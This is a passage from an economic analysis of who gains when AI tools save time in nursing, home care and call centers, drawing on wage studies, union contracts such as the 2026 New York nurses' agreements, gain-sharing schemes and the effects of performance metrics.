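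Firms' value added rises and falls for many reasons, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of a new technology. Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova and colleagues came closer in *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019) by comparing US firms whose patent applications succeeded at first with firms whose applications were initially rejected. Workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar from a valuable patent. The money went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the pay scale, and the share was about twice as large for workers who had been at the firm since it applied. Kline and colleagues concluded that firms share most with the people who are most expensive to replace. Most care aides are women in low-paid jobs with high turnover, so 30% is probably too high for them.

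Danish workers who used AI chatbots had no measurable rise in earnings. Call-center agents paid output bonuses may benefit from AI only until managers raise their targets.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of UK unions, cites a King's College London study in *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*. The study found that firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%, while their average pay rose by more than £1,300. Some of that increase may have come from cutting lower-paid junior posts. For example, if a firm with 80 senior staff on £45,000 and 20 juniors on £25,000 sheds five juniors, its average pay rises by £842 without anyone getting a raise.

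### Why care pay may respond little

The wage a care worker could earn elsewhere depends on how many other employers want her skills. Evidence from Austria suggests that workers' bargaining power comes from the prospect of another job rather than from unemployment benefits. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and colleagues (2020) found in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* that wages barely moved when the government raised those benefits. A nurse whose city has one hospital system therefore has little bargaining power, even if she could afford to be out of work for a while.

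Hospital mergers show how much competition for staff can affect wages. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2021) compared pay at US hospitals before and after mergers. Over the four years after the mergers that most reduced local competition for staff, wages for nurses and pharmacy workers were 6.8% lower than they would otherwise have been, according to a summary by the health policy foundation NIHCM (2021). Wages for skilled staff outside medicine, such as employee benefits specialists, were 4% lower. The paper found no clear effect on wages for cafeteria workers, who can take similar jobs outside hospitals, or after mergers between hospitals in different local markets.

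At the top of Card and colleagues' range of estimates, a 10% productivity gain would raise a nurse's pay by 1.5%. A large merger would lower it by more than 6%. Smaller changes in competition seem to have smaller effects. CEPR, a left-leaning US think tank, estimates that a typical rise in hospital concentration in a small metropolitan area lowers nurses' pay by about 70 cents an hour, or 2%.

Economists call an employer's power to hold down wages monopsony. Douglas Staiger, Joanne Spetz and Ciaran Phibbs (2010) measured it in *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?*, using a change in how US veterans' hospitals set nurses' pay. Their estimate implies that a hospital offering 10% more would attract only about 1% more nurses in the short run. In the textbook model, such a hospital would pay nurses less than a tenth of what their work brings in. Hospitals don't pay that little, so either nurses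 respond more strongly over several years or hospitals use only part of their power.

Aides' pay may instead follow the local market for low-wage work, since many aides could also work in shops or warehouses. When a state staffing minimum required some California nursing homes to hire more aides, those homes did not raise aides' pay relative to other homes, which suggests that they could recruit at the going rate. If so, a tool that made one employer more productive would hardly affect its aides' pay unless most local employers gained too.

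Governments also hold down pay by setting national scales. England's National Health Service pays nurses on such a scale, with modest additions for expensive areas such as London, so a hospital whose nurses become more productive cannot simply raise their basic pay. Carol Propper and John Van Reenen's *Can Pay Regulation Kill?* (2010) found that death rates after emergency heart attacks were about 7% higher where wages outside nursing were 10% higher, probably because hospitals there struggled to recruit and keep experienced nurses. But a national scale also protects nurses in areas with few employers, where local bargaining might leave them worse off.

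Payers can instead insist that part of their money goes to wages. Some US states have attached such conditions to Medicaid payments. Reagan Baughman and Kristin Smith (2010) found that direct care workers in these states earned up to 12% more an hour than those elsewhere. A 2024 federal rule would require agencies, from 2030, to spend 80% of Medicaid payments for certain home care services on workers' compensation. Out of a $30 hourly fee, $24 would go to the aide's wages, benefits and payroll taxes. The other $6 would have to cover the agency's AI software, rent and office staff. If the software saved only office costs, the agency could keep the saving.

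### Robots and software in nursing homes

Earlier technology offers some evidence on whether care workers keep their jobs when machines take over part of the work. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) examines Japanese nursing homes that bought robots, including devices that lift residents and sensors that monitor them at night. Homes that are already growing may be more likely to buy robots, so the paper uses regional differences in government subsidies to separate the effect of the robots from that of growth.

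Robots increased employment, but the extra nurses and care workers were on flexible contracts, which in Japan usually offer less security than regular ones. Nursing homes with robots had less trouble keeping staff, while the monthly pay of their regular nurses fell. Eggleston and colleagues see the lower pay as consistent with a lighter burden of care. If nurses were working fewer night shifts, for example, some may have preferred the new arrangement, though they would have gained easier work rather than more money.

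*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, followed homes over time and looked at what staff did. Robot adoption was associated with more employment, fewer pressure ulcers and less use of physical restraints. Care workers also shifted effort toward tasks that need human touch, as we would expect from Folbre's argument about attachment to clients. Robots may not have caused these differences, since well-run homes may do better in all these respects with or without them.

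Japan's staffing rules helped keep people employed, since care homes generally need at least one nursing or care worker for every three residents. In 2024 the government lowered the minimum to 0.9 workers for every three residents in one type of private care home, provided the home uses technology and meets certain conditions. A home with 90 residents can now employ 27 workers instead of 30. The technology may make that safe, but once the rule changes, most of the gain goes to the employer or the payer.

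Automation had mixed effects on nurse staffing in U.S. nursing homes. Susan Lu, Huaxia Rui and Abraham Seidmann (2018) studied clinical information systems from 2006 to 2012 in *Does Technology Substitute for Nurses?* After adopting the software, high-end homes reduced licensed nurse staffing by 5.8%, while low-end homes increased it by 7.6%. In a home with 20 licensed nurses, that is a loss of about one nurse or a gain of about one and a half.

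Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to each home's position in its local market. High-end homes already had plenty of nurses, so the software mostly replaced labor. In low-end homes, nurses achieved more with the software, which made it worth hiring more of them to compete on quality. Clinical quality ratings rose by 6.9% on average, but homes also admitted 14.7% fewer of the less profitable residents, so some people with the least profitable insurance lost access to a home that had improved.

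The studies are a good reason to doubt that saving time automatically reduces the number of care jobs. But neither technology could write a note or hold a conversation, so the studies cannot be used to predict the effects of software that does more of the work.

### The New York nurses' contracts

Prager and Schmitt also found that mergers slowed wages less where unions were strong, so union contracts are an obvious place to look for workers' share of productivity gains. In January 2026, nearly 15,000 nurses at three New York City hospital systems went on strike, some for 41 days. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, won raises of about 4% a year for three years and what it called the first safeguards against AI in all the contracts, according to its *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026).

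The news site Gothamist reviewed agreements at three of the hospitals. Under these agreements, nurses may use their clinical judgment to override an AI recommendation and may raise concerns about technology without repercussions. If AI shrinks the workforce, management has to meet with the union.

That last promise is weak. Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, quotes the clause, which applies when AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees". The two sides then "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Schreiber writes for the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leaders, but his reading of the clause is fair. The clause requires a discussion but does not forbid layoffs, and it leaves the union to show that AI was the direct cause.

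The staffing terms in the same contracts may better protect the time AI saves nurses. A 2023 agreement, which the new contracts kept, lets arbitrators penalize hospitals for understaffing. If AI note-taking frees half an hour per nurse and a hospital responds by giving each nurse more patients than the contract allows, it risks a fine. Enforcement can be slow, though. Schreiber reports that an arbitrator awarded NewYork-Presbyterian nurses about $400,000 for staffing violations and that the hospital withheld the money while it appealed.

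Hospitals argue they cannot afford to promise much more. Kenneth Raske, who heads the Greater New York Hospital Association, told Gothamist that hospitals had federal COVID relief during the previous talks and now face Medicaid cuts. He said they "cannot be held hostage" to unrealistic demands. In the bargaining formula, lower payments from insurers reduce *v*, which leaves less to divide even if AI saves time.

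### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

Nurses tested the AI clause within months. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, employed 12 registered nurses in utilization review, which means checking patients' files and making the case for insurers to pay for the care. On May 28 it wrote to all 12, saying it would eliminate their positions in 45 days, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. The union says the hospital is replacing them with AI-powered software from Datavant.

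Montefiore's version of the clause applies if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing. The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, because managers had not met with it first. *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026) reports that hospital executives responded that the AI clause may not apply because they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses for the job.

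The hospital has called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the new technology to Bronx Times as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". It denies having replaced workers with Datavant, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*. Ajita Mathew, a Montefiore nurse, told Bronx Times that managers had described someone clicking on the relevant parts of a patient's chart to send to the insurer, but had not made clear whether a nurse or a machine would do it.

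*Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the nurses filed the second grievance in December. They suspect that managers are doing some of the work that Datavant was supposed to take over. If they are right, part of the saving comes from moving tasks to people outside the union and has little to do with AI. Neither grievance had produced a reported ruling by early December. The case suggests that a clause about outsourcing would protect such jobs better than one about AI, because it would apply whatever software the contractor runs.

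Another part of the contract gives the nurses some protection by letting them use their seniority to claim other jobs in the hospital, but some are retiring instead. Montefiore's saving depends on what the nurses do next, because a nurse who fills a vacancy saves the hospital the cost of recruiting someone else, while her old work still goes to the contractor.

If each position cost the hospital $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, eliminating 12 would save $1.8 million before Datavant's fee. If an insurer's refusal to pay for a hospital stay costs the hospital $15,000 on average, 120 extra refusals a year, or about two a week, would cancel the saving. Patients could lose too, if insurers refuse to approve treatment that an experienced nurse would have argued for. One of the 12, Marilyn Shuler, wants the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review" and use AI to support nurses,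 according to NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026).

### Allegheny General

In October, about 1,500 nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract that raises pay by nearly 16% on average over three years. It includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). The hospital's owner, Allegheny Health Network, said it was "extremely pleased" with the contract and committed to competitive pay.

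Pennsylvania has no law limiting patients per nurse, so nurses there rely partly on their contract for limits that regulators set in California. How much the AI agreement protects them depends on whether it fixes the number of patients per nurse or, as in New York, only requires a discussion. Nurses will receive the same 16% raise no matter how much, if anything, the AI software saves.

### Call-center agreements

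Call-center unions have had longer to bargain over software. For *Making call center jobs better*, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) surveyed 2,100 US agents represented by the Communications Workers of America, which commissioned the work. About 70% said that managers used monitoring data mainly for discipline. Two-thirds said that managers had used the possibility of layoffs to justify changes in how they ran the workplace. The possibility of layoffs can therefore give managers bargaining power even when no one is laid off.

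All of these agents had union contracts, so a contract alone does not prevent strict monitoring. But conditions varied by employer, with about a third of agents reporting very high stress at the two least stressed companies, compared with over 60% at most of the others. Less stressed workplaces gave more training and used monitoring to develop people's skills. Agents with individual performance pay reported more stress, and those with team-based pay reported less. The survey took place in 2017, before generative AI, and reached only about 5% of the union's members at these employers. Unhappy agents may have been more likely to respond.

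Sean O'Brady, Doellgast's co-author, described more recent agreements to Isaacs (2026, *Angry callers, complex calls*). Many include "bumping rights", which let a worker who is losing a job claim another position in the company. Some stop managers from using performance data to discipline people, and one forbids tracking calls with keyword searches. In cases he studied in Germany and Italy, employers could monitor only teams. If 15 agents take equal numbers of calls and one spends two extra minutes on each call, the team's average call time rises by eight seconds. A manager who sees only the average can't easily tell which agent is taking time with a difficult customer or taking a short break.

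That protection also keeps managers from identifying agents who need help or treat callers badly, which hurts employers and customers. O'Brady says that managers often accept team monitoring anyway, since it reduces the costs of unhealthy work. He is less confident about older protections. US and Canadian unions have long required employers to show just cause before firing someone, but software can now transcribe every call and list every mistake an agent makes, and even the best agents make many.

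| Agreement | Shares money from AI | Protects jobs | Limits monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York hospitals, 2026 | No | Requires a meeting if AI shrinks staff | No, but nurses may override AI |
| Allegheny General, 2026 | No | Aims to protect staffing ratios | Not in the reported terms |
| North American call centers | Not in the cases O'Brady describes | Often, through rights to another post | In some agreements |
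| German and Italian call centers | Not in the cases O'Brady describes | Varies | Yes, to teams |

### Formulas for sharing freed time

Unions and employers know how to write contracts that share productivity gains, because manufacturers have done it for decades. Under Improshare, a plan the engineer Mitchell Fein devised in the 1970s, a firm records how many hours of labor each unit of output used to take. When workers produce the same output in fewer hours, they receive a bonus equal to their pay for half the hours saved. Roger Kaufman's *The Effects of Improshare on Productivity* (1992) surveyed 112 firms that used the plan and found that productivity in the median firm rose by more than 8% in the first year. Firms that chose the plan may have been ready to improve anyway.

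The unit that serves 84 clients a day shows how this could work in care. Before the AI tool, it used 49 eight-hour shifts a week, or 392 hours. With the tool and a tighter schedule, it uses 44 shifts, or 352 hours. Workers would receive pay for half of the 40 saved hours, or $600 a week at $30 an hour. This would raise pay for the 352 hours they still work by 5.7%, to about $31.70 an hour. They could instead take the 20 hours as paid time off, about 27 minutes per shift.

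The 40 hours equal one full-time job, so the bonus is funded by cutting a colleague's job unless the contract also rules out layoffs. Improshare also pays for using fewer hours per client, so it rewards workers for shortening visits as well as paperwork. A version for care would have to count only the minutes the tool saves on notes and other records.

Contracts in other services have given workers shorter hours or severance pay in response to automation. In 2018, the British postal company Royal Mail agreed with the Communication Workers Union to cut the standard week from 39 hours to 38, with the aim of reaching 35 by 2022, as machines took over more parcel sorting. The company missed the 2022 target. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Workers Union's 2023 hotel contracts give workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 for each year of service. The payment makes replacing long-serving staff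 more expensive, but workers who keep their jobs get nothing from it.

The TUC wants British law to go further. It calls for a "digital dividend" and asks the government to make employers bargain over new technology and AI. It also wants workers to elect a third of directors in companies with more than 250 employees. Both measures would raise *B* without setting the size of workers' share, but a hospital or care agency with a fixed budget might still have little to share.

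### The case for technology that raises workers' value

Workers can also gain without bargaining, because some technology makes their skills worth more. *Building pro-worker AI*, by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, sorts technology into five types. They consider technology that creates new tasks the only type that is clearly good for workers, because it creates demand for new expertise, and automation the only type that clearly is not. The other three types can raise or lower the value of workers' skills: tools that make workers better at their existing tasks, tools that improve machines, and "expertise-leveling" tools that open a job to people who previously lacked the training.

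The Alibaba and software-company assistants were mostly of the last kind, which explains why novices gained and the best agents did not. An AI scribe automates typing but may also help a doctor listen better. A task-creating tool might let hospital aides with some training monitor patients at home after surgery, which would be new work with its own pay grade.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms underinvest in such tools because they expect to make more money by automating expertise, and because the AI industry focuses on building machines that surpass people at everything. They acknowledge that the evidence for this imbalance is anecdotal. Their proposals include stronger competition policy, formal ways for workers to influence how employers use AI, and government grants and prizes for useful tools, starting with health care and education.

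They would also change the tax system, which they think favors equipment and software over people. A US employer that pays an aide $60,000 owes $4,590 in payroll tax, but owes no payroll tax on $60,000 of software licenses. Many hospitals are nonprofits that pay no income tax, so payroll tax is the part of the system that matters to them.

Nurses' unions would probably object most to the proposal to loosen licensing rules. If AI let aides safely do some tasks that now require a registered nurse, the wage an aide could earn elsewhere would rise, and the wage a nurse could earn elsewhere might fall. Clients could get help sooner, and payers could pay less for it. California's AB 1979 stops AI from doing licensed work by itself but barely addresses aides who work with AI's help, so licensing rules would still determine which tasks require a nurse.

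New tasks can also disappear. Insurers began asking hospitals to justify treatment, which created office jobs in utilization review for nurses with decades of bedside experience. Montefiore has now cut its utilization review jobs.

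## Evaluation metrics: how what is counted decides who benefits

Laws, payment rules and union contracts limit what an employer can do with the time AI frees. Within those limits, managers mostly base their decisions on figures such as visits per day or minutes per call. If those figures leave out workers' time with clients or their free evenings, managers have little reason to use the freed time for either. Economists have also described how workers neglect tasks that nobody measures and hide productivity gains that would raise their next target.

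### Countable and uncountable work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a nurse puts effort *t₁* into a task the employer can count, such as seeing patients, and *t₂* into one the employer can't, such as listening to them. The employer pays a fixed amount *β* plus a reward of *α* for each unit of measured output *x*:

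w = β + αx

The burden of work on the nurse, C(*t₁* + *t₂*), depends only on her total effort. Up to a certain total, work is no burden. Beyond that, each additional unit of effort burdens her more than the last.

If a nurse earns a bonus for seeing patients and nothing extra for listening to them, even a small bonus draws all her effort into seeing patients, because she puts each additional unit of effort into the task that pays more. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the service is worthless without the part that can't be counted, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even with a good measure of the countable part. On a fixed wage, the nurse still puts in the effort she doesn't find burdensome, and she is willing to divide it as the employer asks. Their own example is a proposal to pay teachers by test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect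 curiosity and creative thinking.

Real carers are unlikely to stop listening altogether, because many are attached to their clients. The next table adds that attachment to the model, with invented numbers. The nurse doesn't mind the first eight units of effort. After that, the cost of each further unit rises steadily from zero, reaching $2 at ten units and $4 at twelve. The satisfaction she gets from another unit of listening starts at $6 and falls steadily, reaching zero at six units.

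| Bonus per unit of countable work | Countable work | Listening | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| $2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| $4 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

A $2 bonus triples countable work, from two units to six. Two of the four extra units come from working harder and two from listening less, but the employer's figures show only the rise in output.

Suppose the nurse also has one unit of paperwork that earns her no bonus and no satisfaction. With the $2 bonus, she still works ten units and listens for four, so her countable work falls from six units to five. If an AI scribe then removes the paperwork, she spends the whole freed unit on countable work, and her patients get no more listening. Without a bonus, she would be as willing to spend that unit on listening as on countable work, if her employer asked her to.

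A target with no bonus attached can work in the same way if workers are reprimanded for missing it. Kaiser's advice nurses say they are reprimanded for long calls.

Employers can also find a way to measure the neglected task, or restrict what workers do. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a restriction can replace a reward when performance is hard to measure, which is one argument for capping the number of clients per worker. They also recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. For example, a call center could set a time target for staff who reset passwords but not for staff who handle complaints. Dividing the work would do more harm on a ward, because a nurse often learns how a patient is coping while doing something countable, such as changing a dressing. In their model, rewarding only one of two tasks is also less of a concern when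 the tasks help each other like this.

### What UK practices did when the payments stopped

The largest test of such rewards in health care began in April 2004, when the UK started paying general practices for meeting quality indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients with a recorded foot check. This scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, originally had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25% of practices' income. Governments later dropped some of the payments, so researchers could study the effects of both starting and stopping them.

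*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, 11 of which allowed comparison with earlier trends. The table shows the median change in recorded quality, in percentage points, compared with what those trends predicted.

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never any payment | 0.0 | −1.9 |
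| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The model predicts the small decline in unpaid care, but the evidence for that decline is weak because it comes from 19 indicators in one study, some of which did not decline. Patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care after the payments began. Rows one and three mostly cover different indicators, so they do not show that withdrawing a payment does more harm than introducing it does good.

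When England stopped paying practices for 12 quality indicators in 2014, much of what changed was what doctors recorded. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, examined 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients. Records of lifestyle advice to people with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points within a year. Doctors have to enter this advice themselves, so they may well have kept giving it without recording it. Thyroid tests, which are recorded automatically, fell by 12 percentage points, so some patients did receive less care. Six indicators that still carried payments barely changed.

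Practices had also learned to game the rules. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year, and sat at the payment target. *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (Medical Xpress, 2023) reports a similar pattern in English hospitals, which had to treat patients within 18 weeks of referral. Activity rose as patients approached the limit and fell afterward, and the researchers suggest that hospitals may have put the target ahead of clinical need. If AI freed a surgeon's time under such a target, the extra slot would probably go to someone in week 17, even if a patient in week five was sicker.

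Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016, partly to free doctors' time for patients, but kept collecting the data for three years. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland with England, which kept the payments. After three years, 10 of 16 indicators were lower in Scotland than they would otherwise have been. Recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness were down 40 percentage points, diabetic foot checks 23 points, and blood pressure control between 10 and 19 points. Flu vaccination and heart drugs, which are harder to leave unrecorded, showed no clear difference, so Morales and colleagues conclude that actual care probably got only slightly worse.

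No data existed on care that the scheme had never counted, so researchers could not examine it. Scotland freed up some of doctors' time to benefit patients, but the available figures could show only what patients had lost. Under the model, listening should have increased as the rewards for countable work disappeared, but nobody knows whether it did.

One earlier study found no decline in eight indicators after their payments were withdrawn, but Morales and colleagues point out that practices were still earning money indirectly for seven of them. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, 29 of 36 practices left the national scheme for a local one that promoted more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, found a small but statistically significant drop in performance on the national measures, which would probably have missed most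 of the benefits of holistic care.

### Why workers hide saved time

When managers base the next target on current output, workers have a reason to produce less than they could. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this practice an almost universal feature of economic planning and analyzed its effect on incentives. Suppose a call-center agent has a target of 100 contacts a week, earning $1 for each contact above it and losing $1 for each one below. Each week, her target moves halfway toward her output from the previous week. One extra contact this week earns her $1 but raises her target by half a contact next week, a quarter the week after, and so on. Those higher targets eventually reduce her pay by almost $1.

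Now an AI tool lets her handle 115 contacts a week with the same time and effort. If she does, she earns $15 in the first week, $7.50 in the second, and about $30 in total by the time the target rises to match her output. If she handles only 105, she earns about $10 in total, $20 less, but handling ten fewer contacts a week at ten minutes each saves her about 87 hours a year.

In a call center that routes calls automatically, an agent can keep the time an AI tool saves her only by taking longer over notes or talking longer with customers. Some customers would benefit, but others would wait longer. Her manager might also conclude that the tool doesn't work.

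New tools make this problem more likely. Bhaskar (2014) notes that it can arise when a firm installs new equipment and both the firm and its workers have to learn what output is now normal. Workers who go slow during a pilot can influence that judgment for years. If the agent's employer promised to keep the target at 100 contacts a week for a year, she would have no reason to hide how many she can handle. Handling 115 would then earn her $780 a week, and customers would get all the extra capacity.

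In services, there is clearer evidence that targets rise after good results than that workers hold back in response. The business school IESE describes a study of 376 travel-retail branches where targets followed past results, and Call Centre Helper, a trade website, warns that reaching 101% of a target one year leads to a demand for 105% the next. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers expected targets to rise if too many agents met them. Korean workers who saved time with AI but reported no extra output may have been hiding the gain, or they may have had no more work to do.

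*The Ratchet Effect* followed managers and executives through nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Their targets rose after good years, but they found the new targets easier to meet, so they had little reason to hold back. Their gains may have been lasting, such as new customers. IESE similarly notes that productivity gains from new technology are more likely to last than gains from extra effort. A higher target after an AI rollout can therefore be fair to agents the tool helps, but not to the most skilled agents, who may gain nothing from it.

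### Eight common metrics

The next table shows where a freed minute tends to go under eight metrics. Most entries are inferences from how each metric is calculated.

| Metric | Where a saved minute tends to go | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Average handle time | The next contact | Transfer hard calls, or end them early so that the customer has to call again |
| Resolutions per hour | The next contact, with less reason to rush | Mark problems as solved too soon, or pick easy ones |
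| Visits per session | Another client | Split one client's problems across two visits |
| Work RVUs | Another visit, or a fuller note that supports a higher fee | Bill a visit as more complex than it was |
| Hours per patient day | Clients or slack if the figure is a minimum, fewer staff if managers want it lower | Count hours that nurses spend away from patients |
| After-hours record time | The worker's evening | Stretch the hours that count as working time |
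| Contact minutes | Longer conversations | Stay in the room while typing |
| Client-reported outcomes | Whatever clients notice, such as attention or shorter waits | Survey only satisfied clients, or avoid difficult ones |

Small differences in how a metric is defined can change who gains. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* defined working hours as the time from 30 minutes before a physician's first appointment to 30 minutes after the last. If a clinic moved the last patient of the day an hour later and left a gap in the afternoon, up to an hour of evening record-keeping would count as working time, although the physician would get home no earlier.

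### One shift under four metrics

In the time ledger's example, an AI tool freed 48 minutes of the worker's shift and checking its output took five, which left 43. Suppose she also spends 2.5 unpaid minutes per client each evening answering messages and reading test results. The table shows what happens if her manager judges her by each metric in turn.

| Managed by | Clients | Contact per client | Slack | Evening work |
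|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 12 | 25 min | 60 min | 30 min |
| Visits per session | 14 | 25 min | 41 min | 35 min |
| After-hours record time | 12 | 25 min | 73 min | 0 min |
| Contact minutes per client | 12 | 28.6 min | 60 min | 30 min |
| Balanced set, at most 13 clients | 13 | 25 min | 60 min | 20.5 min |

When she is judged by visits, she sees two more people, and her employer bills for them if the payer pays by the visit. She loses 19 minutes of slack and five minutes of her evening. She also has a reason to shorten conversations, because cutting two minutes from each of 15 visits would make nearly enough room for another client.

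If the manager measures after-hours work, she does her messages during the shift and keeps all 43 minutes, as a free evening and 13 more minutes of slack. If the manager measures contact minutes per client, she gives all 43 to her clients. Measuring total contact minutes for the shift would instead favor adding clients, even though the metric is meant to protect conversations, because 14 visits of 25 minutes add up to 350 minutes and 12 longer visits to only 343.

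The balanced set caps clients at 13 and requires that contact per client not fall and evening work not rise. Adding one client takes 31 minutes. In this example, the remaining 12 minutes shorten her evening work, though she could instead use them to give each client almost another minute.

A scribe license costs $300 to $500 a month, or $15 to $25 a shift for a worker with 20 shifts. At $45 a visit, one extra client per shift covers the license and leaves the employer $20 to $30. Under the after-hours and contact metrics, the employer has to find the money for the license elsewhere. A cap of 12 clients would protect the worker and her existing clients better, but her employer might then never buy the tool.

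### How researchers and buyers judge AI tools

Evaluations of AI tools also count some gains and leave out others. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) looked at six published evaluations of scribes in everyday use. Five properly measured documentation time and clinicians' satisfaction or burnout. None used an established questionnaire to ask patients how well the clinician communicated, and none compared results by language or ethnic group. Ekstrom worked alone and chose the six as illustrations, so they can't show how common the gap is across all research. Researchers can measure the client's side if they plan to, as shown by the Dutch study in which an observer timed consultations and the emergency departments that asked patients about listening.

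Convenience explains much of the choice of metrics. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* acknowledges choosing outcomes partly by what the health record's analytics tool could supply, and asking clinicians, not patients, how patients found the visits. Rotenstein and colleagues drew their time and visit figures from a database run by the record vendor, Epic. They did not know how often a quarter of the scribe users (452 of 1,809) used the software, partly because some scribe vendors could not supply that information.

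In an editorial on a large study of AI scribes, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, Kaiser Permanente researchers wrote that the evidence reflects the outcomes "easiest to count". They warned that health systems would waste the benefit if they filled the saved time with more visits to pay for the software. Reviews that pool studies can have the same limitation. The plan for one such review, *Use of ambient AI scribe in physicians’ clinical documentation*, covers note quality and physicians' efficiency and satisfaction.

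| Type of evaluation | What it usually counts | Who usually goes unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe trials | Record time, visits, billing, burnout | Clients, payers, and other staff such as human scribes |
| Return-on-investment claims | Hours saved, extra visits or cases, added revenue | Workers' effort, clients, and payers who fund the revenue |
| Public-sector pilots | Administrative time, staff opinions | Clients, and workers whose caseloads rise later |
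| Call-center trials | Problems solved, handle time, customer ratings, turnover | Workers' pay, jobs, and the prices customers pay |

In a return-on-investment calculation, the hospitals that Rotenstein and colleagues studied would count the extra $167 a month per adopter as a return. For insurers and patients it is a cost, and whether they got good value depends on what happened in the extra visits.

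Even on the employer's terms, $167 a month falls $133 to $333 short of the license fee. The larger UCSF estimate in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) also falls short. The Kaiser researchers suggest counting lower staff turnover as well. If replacing a physician costs $500,000 and 7% of physicians leave each year, a scribe that cut the rate to about 6.2% would close even the $333 gap, but a trial would need roughly 15,000 physicians in each group to detect that change. Extra visits show up within weeks, so a finance director who wants proof will look at those.

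Public bodies don't need billing revenue, but their pilots can have similar gaps, as UK councils' evaluations of AI transcription did.

### A minimum set of measures

To show who gained, an evaluation has to cover the worker, the client, the employer and the payer. The table lists one or two measures for each, with a rough estimate of the cost of collecting them for a year in a group of 100 clinicians. The estimates assume that clinicians' time costs $100 an hour and that an observer's or data analyst's costs $50.

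| Who | What to measure | How to collect it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Record time during and after working hours | Existing software logs, 20 analyst hours | $1,000 |
| Worker | Effort and missed breaks | Two-minute survey every month | $4,000 |
| Client | Minutes of conversation | Observer times 500 visits of 25 minutes | $10,400 |
| Client | Communication, and return visits for the same problem | One question added to an existing patient survey, plus visit records, 20 analyst hours | $1,000 |
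| Employer | Visits, billing, staff hours and license fees | Existing accounts, 20 analyst hours | $1,000 |
| Payer | Total paid per client over the year | Insurers' claims data, 80 analyst hours | $4,000 |

The evaluation would cost $21,400 in total, or 4 to 6% of the $360,000 to $600,000 that licenses for 100 clinicians cost each year. Ekstrom suggests the single survey question for organizations that already survey patients. Comparing individual clinicians more reliably would take about 50 completed questionnaires for each, which at $5 apiece would add $25,000 and more than double the cost of the evaluation.

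Payer cost is easy to calculate, but the data are hard to obtain. A clinic sees only its own bills, so insurers would have to share claims, and they may be reluctant to share them with a provider whose coding they dispute. The measure should be the amount paid per client over a year, because a price per visit would miss any extra visits.

The group would also need a comparison, because colleagues without a scribe sped up too in the UCLA trial. Ekstrom suggests introducing the tool clinic by clinic and publishing the evaluation plan beforehand, which would make it harder to drop the client measures if the results disappoint. Ekstrom recommends reporting results separately by language, because speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects. A clinic whose patients often need interpreters might lose much of the time it saves to correcting notes.

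Call centers and home-care agencies could do this more cheaply, because their software already times every contact. They would have to add the questions about effort and collect more from clients than a rating of the last call.

### Does more measurement mean more monitoring?

Workers have good reason to be wary of such metrics. An employer that knows how long every conversation lasts can demand shorter ones, and it could use an effort survey to identify who is coping well enough to take another client. Electronic monitoring is associated with slightly higher stress and no better performance.

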